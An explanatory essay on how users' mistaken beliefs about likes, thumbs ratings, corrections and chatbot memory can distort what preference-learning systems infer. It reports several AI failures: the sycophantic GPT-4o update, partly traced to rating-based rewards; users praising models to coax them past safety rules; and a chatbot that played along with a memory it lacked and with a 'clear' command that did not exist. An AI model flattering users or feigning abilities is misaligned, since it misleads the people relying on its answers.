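An assistant trained on these scores would learn to flatter, although more users were happy with frankness.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, made the assistant excessively obedient and insincerely flattering. According to Frik and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's account, one contributing factor was an additional reward signal based partly on thumbs ratings. The ratings therefore affected the model in at least this case, contrary to the theory in *What's the purpose of thumbs up/down feedback?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the buttons only give customers a "feel good" sense of being heard.

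Ratings can also improve a model. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' feedback on false answers, together with other labelled comparisons, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less prone to invent facts than GPT-3.5. Someone else can check whether a date flagged as false is wrong, but a thumbs-up on a compliment mostly shows that the user liked it.

### Training on complaints

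Liu, Zhang and Choi tested whether written complaints, which contain more information than a thumbs-down, are a better source of training data. From two public collections of conversations, they picked out messages in which users complained about an answer or asked for something it lacked. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the original conversations, then wrote new answers. It was given either the original request alone or the request along with the first answer and the complaint.

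The researchers trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and on 500 longer, more complex questions from WildBench. The table gives the scores after training on WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations with GPT models.

| Training data | MT-Bench: Vicuna, Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna, Mistral |
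|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09, 3.09 | 26.0, −19.0 |
| New answers to randomly chosen requests | 6.19, 5.96 | 28.7, 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38, 5.77 | 28.0, 51.7 |
| Answers rewritten using the complaints | 6.86, 6.32 | 23.4, 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best scores on the easier test but lower scores than ignoring them on the harder one. Results from the other collection were similar, except that the complaints made almost no difference to Mistral on MT-Bench.

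One explanation the researchers suggest is that WildBench requests are already clear. Suppose a user asks for a graph and then complains that the vertical axis has no label. The rewritten answer includes the label, and the small model learns to add something the original request didn't mention. This may help with short, vague requests but do harm when the user has specified exactly what they want. The user had no mistaken belief about the complaint. They meant it to change the next answer in that conversation, but the developer used it to train the small model.

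Some users praise a model strategically. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In one collection, many of these requests came from people who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it to keep it going. They may have been right that praise would help. A company that treated such praise as a sign of quality would be training its model to comply with harmful requests.

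### What mistaken beliefs can explain

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update could be true even if every user understood the thumbs buttons. People may like flattery, or those who like it may rate more often than those who don't. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that daily users were more likely to use the buttons, though the association was weak.

In interviews by Sharma and colleagues, four of the five less experienced users were uncomfortable with ChatGPT telling them what they wanted to hear. All four said either that they hadn't known they could give feedback or that ChatGPT had never asked for it. The sample is small, but if many other people were in the same position, this selection effect would leave too few complaints about flattery in the ratings.

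Mood can affect ratings too. One of Sharma and colleagues' participants usually "yelled" at the assistant three or four times before starting a new chat. One of the eBay users wanted to be able to withdraw feedback sent "in the heat of the moment". Someone who presses thumbs-down after an hour of failed attempts may be judging the whole hour, even though the rating is attached to the last answer.

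Mistaken beliefs could even have made the ratings *less* favourable to flattery. Suppose a user enjoys hearing that their mediocre poem is brilliant but doesn't want an assistant that always flatters them. With the values from the cat example, they press thumbs-up 38% of the time if they wrongly believe this will bring them ten more flattering answers. They press it about 62% of the time if they know that their rating is one among millions and will barely affect what they see, so correcting the mistake would increase the positive ratings for flattery.

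A user who likes constant flattery would do the opposite and press thumbs-up less often after learning that it doesn't bring more flattery. Others might behave like the people in the ultimatum game and rate more strictly once they knew they were training a model for everyone. The overall effect could go either way, and none of these studies recorded both what people thought a rating would do and how they rated. The evidence that mistaken beliefs distort thumbs ratings is therefore much weaker than the evidence that users are poorly informed about what the ratings do.

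### Proposals for telling users

Frik and colleagues propose that companies put a short notice beside the button that submits feedback. The notice would link to a page dedicated to feedback that explains who can see it, how the company uses it and whether anyone will reply. They also recommend giving users at least five to ten seconds to withdraw feedback. Some products currently show a notice only after the user presses a thumbs button, when the company may already have the rating.

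eBay funded the work, two of its employees were among the authors, and it plans to adopt some of the recommendations. The proposals partly serve a company's wish for more feedback, and this can conflict with accuracy. Frik and colleagues advise companies to stress what users will gain, such as "better or more customized recommendations", instead of improvements to the model. For a product that doesn't use ratings to personalize anything, that message would teach people a false dynamics belief.

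An accurate notice for Claude would be less inviting because it would have to state that a rating sends Anthropic the whole conversation, that the conversation may help train later models, and that Anthropic won't combine it with the user's other chats. Many people might not read it. The eBay users found the prototype's privacy notice clear, but some said they would be unlikely to read it in real life, and most said it hadn't changed their understanding of what happened to their data. Frik and colleagues didn't compare ratings from people who had seen the notice with ratings from people who hadn't, so the notice's effect on feedback is unknown.

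## Chat assistants: beliefs about memory, corrections and wording

People also correct chat assistants in ordinary messages, such as "use grams, not cups". Such a correction can take effect in three places, corresponding to the three kinds of memory that Lin (2026) distinguishes in *Six misconceptions about large language models*.

| Where the correction takes effect | When | Whose answers it can change |
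|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | From the next answer | The user's, in that chat |
| A stored memory | In later chats, if the software saves and uses it | The user's |
| A later training run | When the company releases a new model, if it trained on the chat | Everyone's |

With each new message in a conversation, the software also sends the model the earlier ones, up to a length limit, so an instruction such as "use grams" works for as long as the model still receives it. In later chats, the software can send a stored memory in the same way. Only training changes the model itself, and a single correction may make no visible difference to it.

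According to Lin, some people mistakenly think an assistant learns from every chat and remembers them all, while others mistakenly think it retains nothing. Someone who expects a correction to last will ask for grams once and be annoyed when the assistant uses cups again the next day. Someone who expects every chat to start afresh may paste "use grams" into all of them. A preference learner that counted these requests would rate the second person's preference for grams as stronger, even if both people care equally.

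### What users think the assistant remembers

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, mainly about ChatGPT's memory feature. They found four views of the feature but did not count how many people held each.

Some participants thought memory lasted for only one conversation. Others thought their chats became part of the model's training data, and one worried that this had been happening "from the very beginning". A third group pictured ChatGPT actively processing what they typed. One of them imagined it picking out important points and putting them in a separate "memory", which is close to how stored memories work. Many participants, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature, admitted that they didn't know how memory worked.

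According to Zhang and colleagues, people who think memory ends with the conversation open a new chat when the assistant gets stuck on a bad instruction. One participant said that ChatGPT kept changing their code to fit their first requirement, until they had to "start a completely new environment". A new chat fixes this if the instruction exists only in the old conversation. If the software has saved the instruction as a memory, it may come back in the new chat, and the user has to find and delete it. Another participant had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing it.

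Starting a new conversation also leaves no record of the user's complaint. The old conversation ends after a bad answer much as it would after a good one, so a system that learns preferences from conversations could easily treat the bad answer as satisfactory.

Some participants held information back. One left out personal details, and another wanted to keep each task separate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people disclose more when they believe memory ends with the chat. This is plausible, but the interviews didn't include a record of what anyone had typed.

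### What ChatGPT saved

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it. ChatGPT had saved a total of 2,050 memories for 65 of them, so any of those 65 who believed that it kept nothing after a conversation ended would have been wrong.

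ChatGPT also saved details unprompted, so it would have been wrong to believe that it saved only what people asked it to. The researchers searched the messages that led to memories for words such as "remember", "store" and "save", and found a request in only 84 cases (4%). OpenAI explained on its help page in January 2026 that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked.

The 4% may be too low. The search terms given in the paper are English, but 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. A keyword search could also miss an instruction such as "from now on, use grams". Still, the search would have to miss a great many requests to change the conclusion that ChatGPT selected most memories itself.

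Even in conversations where ChatGPT saved at least one memory, only about 9% of the users' messages led to one. A user who types a correction therefore can't assume that it will carry over to later conversations, even with memory switched on.

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what users had written. They got that figure by matching the words in a memory against the user's messages and earlier memories, but a long history will contain many of those words by chance. When they compared memories only with the message that triggered them, the figure was 47%. Their second test is a better guide. An AI model judged whether each memory followed from the user's history, and it rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one of the weak cases, a user had asked for bands like Nirvana and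 ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana."

This memory feature is a preference learner by the definition used so far. About 38% of the entries recorded a wish, goal or preference. The person who asked about Nirvana may well have liked the band, but could also have been choosing a present. Few users would think of a request for music suggestions as feedback, so most have little reason to word it carefully. Dash and colleagues didn't ask participants what they thought ChatGPT was saving, so their data can't show whether people who knew about the memories wrote differently.

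### Mistaken expectations in programming chats

O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for mistaken beliefs in users' messages to a chatbot. They used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with a free chatbot, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models but had no web access, tools or memory of earlier chats, so a message that assumed it had any of these could reflect a misconception.

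The researchers narrowed the collection in several steps:

1. They kept the 11,429 conversations that were labelled as English and contained code in the programming language Python.
2. One AI model flagged anything that might fit one of eight misconceptions, and a second model rechecked those cases. This left 957 conversations.
3. A third model labelled the candidates, and at least one researcher reviewed every conversation it had managed to label.
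4. The researchers removed duplicates and conversations that weren't fully in English, which left 754.

Of these, 450 showed at least one possible misconception. The table gives the number of conversations for each of the eight possible misconceptions, and a few conversations are counted more than once.

| What the user seemed to expect of the chatbot | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Read a web page or other online source | 221 |
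| Calculate like a calculator | 85 |
| Run code | 84 |
| Produce a picture, sound or other non-text output | 62 |
| Remember an earlier chat | 8 |
| Use the person's own computer | 7 |
| Know about software released after its training | 6 |
| Clear the conversation on command | 5 |

Most of these beliefs are about what the chatbot can do. Only the expectations about remembering and clearing, which total 13 cases, concern what happens to text the user has already typed.

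The 450 conversations are 60% of the 754 checked, but this doesn't mean that 60% of users were mistaken, because software had selected the 754 as likely cases. The 450 are about 4% of all 11,429 Python conversations, but that figure is too low because the software missed an unknown number of cases and the researchers removed duplicates. In an earlier random sample of 500 conversations, the researchers flagged 50, or 10%, using a longer list of misconceptions. None of these figures covers people who don't program, or mistaken beliefs that never show in a message.

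A message is also uncertain evidence of what the user believes. Someone who asks a chatbot to draw a graph may think it can, may be testing it, or may have pasted in a homework question without reading it closely. O'Brien and colleagues dropped some categories for this reason. They couldn't agree, for instance, on whether someone who asks if a program "works" expects the chatbot to run it. Even with the clearer categories, three researchers separately labelled 30 conversations and reached an agreement score of only 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.72 after they discussed their differences and tightened the rules.

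The chatbot often did little to correct users' mistakes. A search for phrases such as "I cannot" found an explicit refusal in only 31% of the 450 conversations, although it would have missed subtler corrections. When one person explained that their laptop had died during an earlier chat about physics, the chatbot offered to continue that conversation, even though it had no record of it. Five people tried to wipe the conversation, usually by typing "clear", and the chatbot told none of them that no such command existed.

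Users may correct their beliefs faster when the chatbot fails clearly. It explicitly refused in 63% of the conversations about pictures and other non-text output, and no user had more than one such conversation. It refused in only 25% of the conversations about web pages, where it could make up a summary, and 18% of the users in that group tried again in another conversation. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who got a clear refusal may instead have stopped using the chatbot.

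### Politeness, threats and tips

Some people think an assistant will give better answers if they are polite to it, threaten it or promise it a tip. These beliefs matter for preference learning because politeness meant to improve the next answer can be mistaken for satisfaction, and a threat can be mistaken for anger.

Polite wording is fairly uncommon, at least in chats that people choose to share. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, compared 1,000 English messages to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The share of requests with markers such as "please" or "thank you" fell from 16.2% to 10.9%. Different people were using ChatGPT by 2025, so the drop doesn't show that anyone became less polite. The study also doesn't show how many polite users expected better answers and how many were polite out of habit.

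The evidence that tone affects accuracy is weak. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 50 questions, each worded in five tones. It answered 84.8% correctly when the wording was very rude and 80.8% when it was very polite, a difference of two questions.

The same researchers later ran a larger test with 570 multiple-choice questions, seven tones and four models, repeating each combination ten times (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*). Threatening prompts said the model's "environment" would be wiped if it chose the wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the tones.

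| Tone | GPT-4o | GPT-5 nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 88.5 | 86.3 | 88.5 | 86.5 |
| Neutral | 87.8 | 86.4 | 90.1 | 88.3 |
| Very rude | 88.2 | 87.0 | 87.7 | 86.0 |
| Threatening | 88.7 | 86.9 | 88.6 | 87.0 |

This time GPT-4o did no better with very rude wording than with very polite wording, although a milder rude tone gave its best result of the seven tones (89.0%). With the threat, the two OpenAI models did slightly better than with neutral wording, and the two Google models did slightly worse. No model's accuracy varied by more than three percentage points across the seven tones.

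Answer length varied much more, by up to 44%, but tone may not be the reason. The rude message told the model not to "give any extra text", and the neutral one asked for a single letter. A polite request for a short answer might have shortened the answers just as much.

Other tests also found no dependable benefit from polite or emotional wording. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that politeness sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and that it was hard to predict which. *No Universal Courtesy*, a 2026 test of five models in English, Hindi and Spanish, found that the effects of politeness depended on the model and the language. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) concludes that the effects of adding a fixed emotional phrase are too small and inconsistent to rely on.

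*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight tasks, such as adding numbers and solving small sudokus. Offering to pay the models for each correct answer had no detectable effect. They always got the additions right, so those scores couldn't improve, but they solved only a quarter of the sudokus, which left plenty of room for improvement.

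Wording can still matter on writing tasks. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models for essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations. When they added a plea to perform well, a panel of AI judges preferred the result in 76.8% of the comparisons that had a winner. Promising that a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high rather than one it had ranked low made no clear difference (51.2%). The pleas also produced longer texts, which the judges tended to prefer, so human readers might see less improvement.

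Writing "this really matters, do your best" may help with an essay, but offering a $200 tip for a correct sum probably doesn't. Users choose both wordings to get a better answer, just as some users praised models to get them to break their safety rules. A preference learner that took a threat used this way as a sign of anger would be wrong about the user's mood, whether or not the threat worked.

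### An angry message about grams

Real anger can mislead a preference learner too. Suppose two people each ask an assistant for a curry recipe in three separate chats. Both like the recipes but want the quantities in grams, and each time the assistant uses cups. The assistant has no memory of earlier chats. One user knows this, but the other thinks the first correction should have been enough.

In this invented example, getting cups adds 1 point to either user's annoyance. For the second user, each earlier correction that the assistant seems to have ignored adds another 3 points.

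| Chat | Annoyance of the user who expects no memory | Annoyance of the user who expects memory |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 4 |
| Third | 1 | 7 |
| Average | 1 | 4 |

The first user types "grams, please" three times. By the third chat, the second user is typing "How many times do I have to tell you?"

A preference learner that infers dislike from the tone of the reply will estimate that the second user dislikes the answers four times as much. It may also misidentify what they dislike. The last message doesn't mention grams, so a learner that processes each chat separately will probably attribute the dislike to the curry, and could mark down a recipe that the user liked. This error grows with each repetition, whereas the error in the cat example stayed the same size with more data.

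The learner would make the same mistake about the curry even if the user's belief were true. If the assistant did have a memory and had saved the preference for grams but failed to apply it, the user would be right to complain, but the complaint would still be about the memory. A third user might give up and convert the cups themselves, and the record would then contain no complaint.

In a milder case from the WildChat logs, one user returned to code that "you and i were working on earlier" and pasted in a script. When the chatbot described the script in general terms, the user objected that the chatbot had been providing corrections, and later added, "no, i gave you the script already". Without the earlier chat, these messages look like criticism of the description. O'Brien and colleagues think the user assumed the chatbot remembered their work together. None of these studies measured how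 often developers' software misreads such messages.

### Beliefs that go out of date

The WildChat user's assumption was false because that chatbot had no memory. The same assumption about ChatGPT could have been true in January 2026, if the user had memory switched on and ChatGPT had saved something about the project. The people in China who thought memory ended with the conversation would have been right about ChatGPT before OpenAI added the feature. They may have learned how it worked and then missed the change.

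O'Brien and colleagues note that several of their eight misconceptions would not be mistakes with a current assistant that can browse the web or run code. Whether a belief is mistaken can also differ between users at the same time. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT the ability to run Python in 2023, it first offered this as an option to paying subscribers, so two people could have typed the same request on the same day and only one would have been wrong to expect ChatGPT to run code.

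Beliefs about tone may become outdated in the same way. Kumar and Dobariya's first result with GPT-4o was the opposite of a 2024 study they cite by Yin and colleagues, in which rude prompts often led to worse answers. The two studies used different tasks, so newer models may not explain the difference. But someone who read about either result and changed how they write to every assistant would be relying on a finding about particular models. The newest models in these tests date from early 2026, and later ones may respond differently again.

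Product changes also make old feedback harder to interpret. When a user says "I already told you that" in the first message of a chat, the complaint reflects a mistaken belief if the assistant has no memory yet, but may describe a real fault once memory has been added. To tell the two apart, a company that combined complaints from both periods would need to know which version each person was using and whether memory was switched on.

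## Which data would separate mistaken beliefs from preferences

A company can find out how an assistant responded to someone by looking up which version they used and whether memory was on, but it can't tell from these records what the user expected. Collecting more feedback logs doesn't solve this, because very different combinations of belief and preference can produce the same behaviour.

The user in the cat example presses "like" on 38% of cat videos, which the logistic rule converts into a V of about −0.5. But V is u + n × w, where u is the value of the like itself, n is the expected number of later cat videos, and w is the value of each one. Every row of this table gives a V of −0.5.

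| User | u | n | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys the video, but expects ten more and would rather not have them | 0.5 | 10 | −0.1 |
| Dislikes the video and doesn't think ahead | −0.5 | 0 | Any value |
| Enjoys the video and expects only one more, but would hate it | 0.5 | 1 | −1.0 |
| Enjoys the video and wants more, but thinks a like removes ten | 0.5 | −10 | 0.1 |

The user in the bottom row wants more cats, and the user in the row above doesn't want any more. With a million observations, the company could estimate V very precisely and still not know which of these users it has.

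Economists who study choices over time have the same problem. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that choices reveal only the differences in value between actions. By their count, a problem with two situations and two actions has 11 unknown quantities, while behaviour supplies two numbers. Some of the unknowns are linked, since probabilities must add up to one, but there are still too many to work out from behaviour alone.

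They also describe an explanation that always fits, because it ignores the future and sets the reward for each action according to how often the person chooses it. A preference learner that assumes naive users infers rewards in much the same way, so a company can't discover its mistake by checking how well the model fits the log. The mistake shows only when beliefs change. If the company convinced everyone that a like brings one more video, the top-row user's like rate would rise to 60%, while the rate for the user who doesn't think ahead would stay at 38%.

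The usual solution is to assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match what happens. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. It is false for the cat user and leads to the wrong value of −0.4 for the like.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour isn't enough to separate mistaken beliefs from preferences. They explain behaviour with a *reward function*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes any false beliefs and biases. Any reward function can produce any behaviour if paired with the right planner.

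Some of the simplest explanations of a person's behavior are absurd. The person might want nothing and just happen to act this way, might always do exactly what they want, or might always do exactly what they want to avoid. A sensible explanation is probably more complicated, because it has to include when and how the person makes mistakes.

Every explanation of a person's behavior also has an opposite that is about equally simple, in which the person wants the reverse and plans as badly as possible. The top and bottom rows of the table are a mild version of this. The two rows have opposite wishes about later cat videos and opposite beliefs about what a like does, but the same like rate.

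Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The learner can't get these from observation alone, even by watching the person in many situations. Part of the argument is informal, because a "sensible" explanation has no exact definition. But if the planner (the process that turns preferences into actions) can be anything at all, it follows directly that different preferences can explain the same behaviour.

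The choice model for the cat video is much more restrictive. It assumes that people usually choose what seems better to them and that their mistakes come from the wrong n. This normative assumption may be false for someone scrolling half asleep, but if it holds, only three unknowns remain, and researchers can try to measure them separately.

Without those measurements, a company could still estimate a range for u. If w is −0.1 and users expect anywhere from one to ten more cat videos, u lies between −0.4 and 0.5, so the company would know that it can't tell whether users like the video. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a similar approach to AI agents, examining which actions remain possible when an observer is unsure how an agent understands its environment.

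### Inferring beliefs from known goals

When researchers know what someone wants, that person's actions can reveal what they believe. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis players choosing where to serve. A server presumably wants to win the game, so researchers could use the serves to estimate how players thought each direction affected their chances.

Reddy and colleagues developed a general method from this idea. They observe someone doing tasks with known goals and search for the rules under which those actions would have made the most sense. They then assume the person believes these rules, and use them to infer what the person wants in a new task.

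Separating mistaken beliefs from preferences requires data on a person pursuing more than one goal. With a single task, an algorithm could explain every action by assuming that the person expected it to lead straight to the goal. Observing the person pursue several different goals rules out most explanations of this kind.

The researchers tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They used nine landing sites, and players often crashed. When the researchers compared versions of the game's physics, a slower game explained the players' actions better than the real one.

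Their software then estimated where players expected each button press to take the spacecraft, and fired the thrusters to take it there. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7.

The estimated physics was useful, but players may not have believed the game worked that way. Someone who knows how fast the spacecraft falls but reacts too slowly could crash the same way. The assistance also reduced the average speed by 30%, which would help a player with slow reactions whatever they believed. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know the real rules but plan with simpler ones to save effort.

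Simulations gave a clearer test, because the researchers had chosen the false beliefs. In one, a simulated user moved around a grid with scrambled controls, so that pressing "left" might move it down. The method recovered what the user thought the buttons did, and could then infer the user's goals. Standard inverse reinforcement learning got the goals wrong. Estimating beliefs and goals together worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

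Researchers could do something similar with a feed. They could give people new accounts and the goal "make this feed show gardening", pay a bonus for each gardening post that appears, and record what people do. Suppose participants choose to like a gardening post rather than search for gardening 73% of the time, which implies that they value liking 1.0 more than searching. If the two take equal effort and the bonus makes each gardening post worth 0.2, participants believe that a like brings five more gardening posts than a search does.

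That would not show whether they expect six posts from a like and one from a search, or twenty from a like and fifteen from a search. They may also prefer pressing "like". A second goal, such as removing football from the feed, would help check this, because someone who still pressed "like" on football posts would probably be acting out of habit.

### Solving the cat example

Four measurements are enough to solve the cat example, if the assumptions in the table hold.

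| Measurement | Result | What it gives | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like rate in ordinary use | 38% | u + n × w = −0.5 | People follow the logistic rule |
| Like rate in a no-learning condition | 62% | u = 0.5 | People believe the promise, and it changes nothing else about the like |
| Choices between feeds with and without extra cat videos | −0.1 per video | w = −0.1 | The values of separate videos add up |
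| Number of later cat videos when the system randomly ignores some likes | One more after a like that counts | True n = 1 | The count covers the period that users have in mind |

The no-learning condition removes the term n × w, so subtracting the second value of V from the first gives the future loss that users expect, −0.5 − 0.5 = −1.0. Dividing this by −0.1 gives the ten cat videos they believe a like will bring. A like actually brings one, which would lower V by only 0.1. The other 0.9 of the expected loss comes from the mistaken belief. A well-informed user with the same tastes would press "like" 60% of the time.

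The calculation also assumes that people choose equally carefully in both conditions. If they pay less attention when nothing depends on their likes, the like rate will move towards 50% and the future downside will seem smaller than it is.

The value of −0.1 may be the hardest figure to measure, because it has to be on the same scale as V. Researchers could offer people two feeds that differ by one cat video. With a value of −0.1, people would choose the feed without the extra video only 52.5% of the time, and researchers would need about 40,000 choices to measure w to within a fifth of its value. If the feeds differed by ten cat videos, people would choose the one without them 73% of the time, and about 500 choices would give the same relative precision. But this works only if people dislike the tenth cat video exactly as much as the first.

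An error in w changes the result little here. If the true value were −0.2, the users would expect five more videos instead of ten, but the mistaken part of the cost would fall only from 0.9 to 0.8, because a like actually brings one more video.

Averages can hide very different beliefs. If half the users expected 20 more cat videos and half expected none, the overall like rate would be about 40%. The calculation would give about 9 expected videos, a number no user believes. Studying one person at a time avoids this problem but gives imprecise answers. Even with 100 similar videos in each condition, the estimate for a single user would be between 4 and 16 expected videos.

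### Comparing the designs

Few studies have collected even two of the necessary measurements. The table compares six ways to collect them and, for each, lists the case that came closest.

| Design | What it identifies | What it assumes | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized descriptions of the algorithm | How a change in belief affects feedback | People believe the description and aren't just trying to please the researchers | The music player used by Cen and colleagues |
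| No-learning condition | The value of an action apart from later output | People believe the promise and drop old habits | The ultimatum game with and without AI training |
| Asking what will follow a like | The dynamics belief that people state | They can put it into words or numbers, and act on it | The survey in which YouTube users rated feed controls |
| Set goals | Which actions people think will work | They pursue only the set goal | The AuPair radio quiz, with goals such as hearing more artists like the Beatles |
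| Randomized system responses | The true response | The effect appears while researchers are measuring | Mozilla's placebo button |
| Later satisfaction ratings | How much people value what they were shown | They judge it fairly and don't use the rating to steer | Facebook's survey of Reels viewers, though it asked about the video they had just seen |

Liu, Wu and Resnick came fairly close to comparing users' beliefs about YouTube's controls with what the controls actually do. But they tested the controls on simulated accounts, not the accounts of the people they surveyed, and they didn't measure how much those people minded each unwanted video.

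Researchers could learn much more from describing the algorithm to users if the descriptions included numbers. Suppose they tell one group that a like brings one more cat video and another group that it brings ten. If both groups believe this, V will be 0.4 for the first and −0.5 for the second. The difference of −0.9 comes from nine extra videos, so each is worth −0.1. With no extra videos, V would be 0.5, which is the value of the like itself. The researchers could then use the ordinary like rate to find what people believed before they read any description, without needing a no-learning condition.

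Rawat and Rust cite a related proof that researchers can recover someone's rewards, up to a constant, by observing that person in two environments with sufficiently different rules. For feeds, users' beliefs about the rules have to differ between the two environments, so changing the algorithm won't help if users don't notice.

The weakness of this design is that people may only half believe the description. Suppose they start out expecting ten videos and move halfway towards the number they read. The group told "one" will expect 5.5, and its V will be −0.05. Researchers who assume full belief will estimate that w is −0.05 and u is zero, and wrongly conclude that users don't enjoy the cat video. Asking people what they expect after they read the description would show how far they believed it. At least one description must also be false, which could make people less willing to believe the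 company next time.

Asking people about their beliefs can be useful even if they don't act on those beliefs. If someone expects a "like" to bring ten more cat videos, but presses "like" just as often in a condition where the system doesn't learn from likes, their mistaken belief may not be affecting their feedback. The company would then have no reason to correct their likes.

Randomizing how the system responds to users' actions is the most direct way to find out whether their beliefs about it are correct, though it doesn't show what those beliefs are or what users want. Search engines do something similar when they swap results to measure position bias. Companies would need to be careful about which actions they randomly ignore, because ignoring a request to hide posts about suicide could do much more harm than ignoring a like on a cat video.

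An assistant's developer could use several of these designs for the request to use grams. The software could ask everyone who makes the request whether they expect to get grams next time, then save the request for a random subset of them. If people who expected memory complain more than others when the assistant uses cups, the developer can estimate how much of the anger is about memory rather than the recipe. A rating the next day could show whether users liked the curry.

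### Doubt, habit and privacy

A no-learning condition works only if people believe the promise that the system won't learn from them, and some will doubt it, like the Xiaohongshu user who wasn't sure that personalization was off. The next table shows how doubt and two other problems would affect the cat example. In every row, the true values are that users expect ten more videos and that 0.9 of the cost is mistaken.

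| Problem | Like rate in the no-learning condition | Videos that users seem to expect | Cost that seems mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 10 | 0.9 |
| Half the users don't believe the promise | 50% | 5 | 0.4 |
| Half the value of a like came from telling the system something | 56% | 7.5 | 0.65 |
| Users feel freer because nobody keeps a record, which adds 0.5 to the value of a like | 73% | 15 | 1.4 |

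When some participants doubt what they are told, the effect of beliefs looks smaller than it is. Researchers who still find a large difference can be fairly confident that beliefs matter, as long as nothing else is increasing the difference. A null result would be much weaker evidence that beliefs don't matter, because doubt could have hidden an effect.

Habit has the same effect as doubt, and may have influenced both the music-player listeners who expected no recommendations and the ultimatum-game players whose training had stopped. A longer no-learning condition might help separate habit from doubt. If the like rate rises over several days while a control group's stays the same, old habits are probably fading.

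Privacy concerns can make the effect of beliefs look larger, because some people, like those in the TikTok survey, would watch different things if nobody kept a record. Researchers could separate this from steering with two versions of the no-learning condition, one in which the company keeps a record but promises not to use it for recommendations, and one in which it keeps no record. A difference in viewing between the two would suggest that people cared about the record itself.

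### Conflicting desires

People with no theory of the algorithm may also skip a video they would enjoy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest may finish the bowl while hoping the host won't refill it. A host who goes by the guest's behaviour will bring more, even if the host only wants the guest to be happy.

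One model treats a viewer as two decision-makers. An impulsive "system 1" moves on to the next video whenever the current one appeals to it. A forward-looking "system 2" gets to decide whether to leave only when the current video doesn't appeal to system 1. Once the viewer has had enough, they will watch one more video on average before leaving if half the videos appeal to system 1, and nine more if nine in ten do. The platform records a longer session, but the viewer gains nothing from the extra videos.

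Someone who knows they have trouble resisting tempting videos may skip the first one or stay off the app. Either choice could look like strategization, meaning an attempt to steer the feed, but the same person would have the same reason to avoid a tempting magazine, which doesn't adapt to its readers. Cen and colleagues also treat strategization and avoiding temptation as distinct. A no-learning condition, in which the feed doesn't adapt to what viewers do, can help separate them. Viewers who skipped videos only to steer the feed should start watching them, while those who were avoiding temptation should keep skipping.

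The test fails when people steer the feed because they are easily tempted. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose system 2 decides whether to start watching and whose system 1 decides how long to continue. One of its examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting.

Suppose tempting videos hold a viewer for ten minutes on average and more worthwhile ones for four, and the platform maximizes viewing time. If the viewer always watches the worthwhile videos, recommending them brings the platform more time only when the viewer starts fewer than 40% of the tempting ones. Skipping a tempting video gives up some enjoyment now for a better feed later, so it makes sense only for viewers who look far enough ahead. Shirali finds that a signal that takes a little effort,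 such as an extra click, can greatly reduce how far ahead they need to look.

These viewers are strategic, and their beliefs may be entirely correct, but they value later videos differently at different times. Suppose the user in the bottom row of the first table says the day before that each further cat video is worth −0.1, but while scrolling chooses as if each were worth 0.1. If researchers used the second figure, they would divide −1.0 by 0.1 and conclude that the user expects a like to *remove* ten cat videos. That belief is so strange that researchers should suspect conflicting desires before accepting that anyone holds it.

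Kleinberg and colleagues treat a person's deliberate (system 2) wishes as their actual preferences. That seems right for someone who regrets losing an evening to videos, but people can also overestimate how much they would enjoy a feed of documentaries. Later satisfaction ratings can provide evidence about whether they did, but deciding which of a person's conflicting wishes should count still requires a normative assumption.

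### Why strategic feedback is worth keeping

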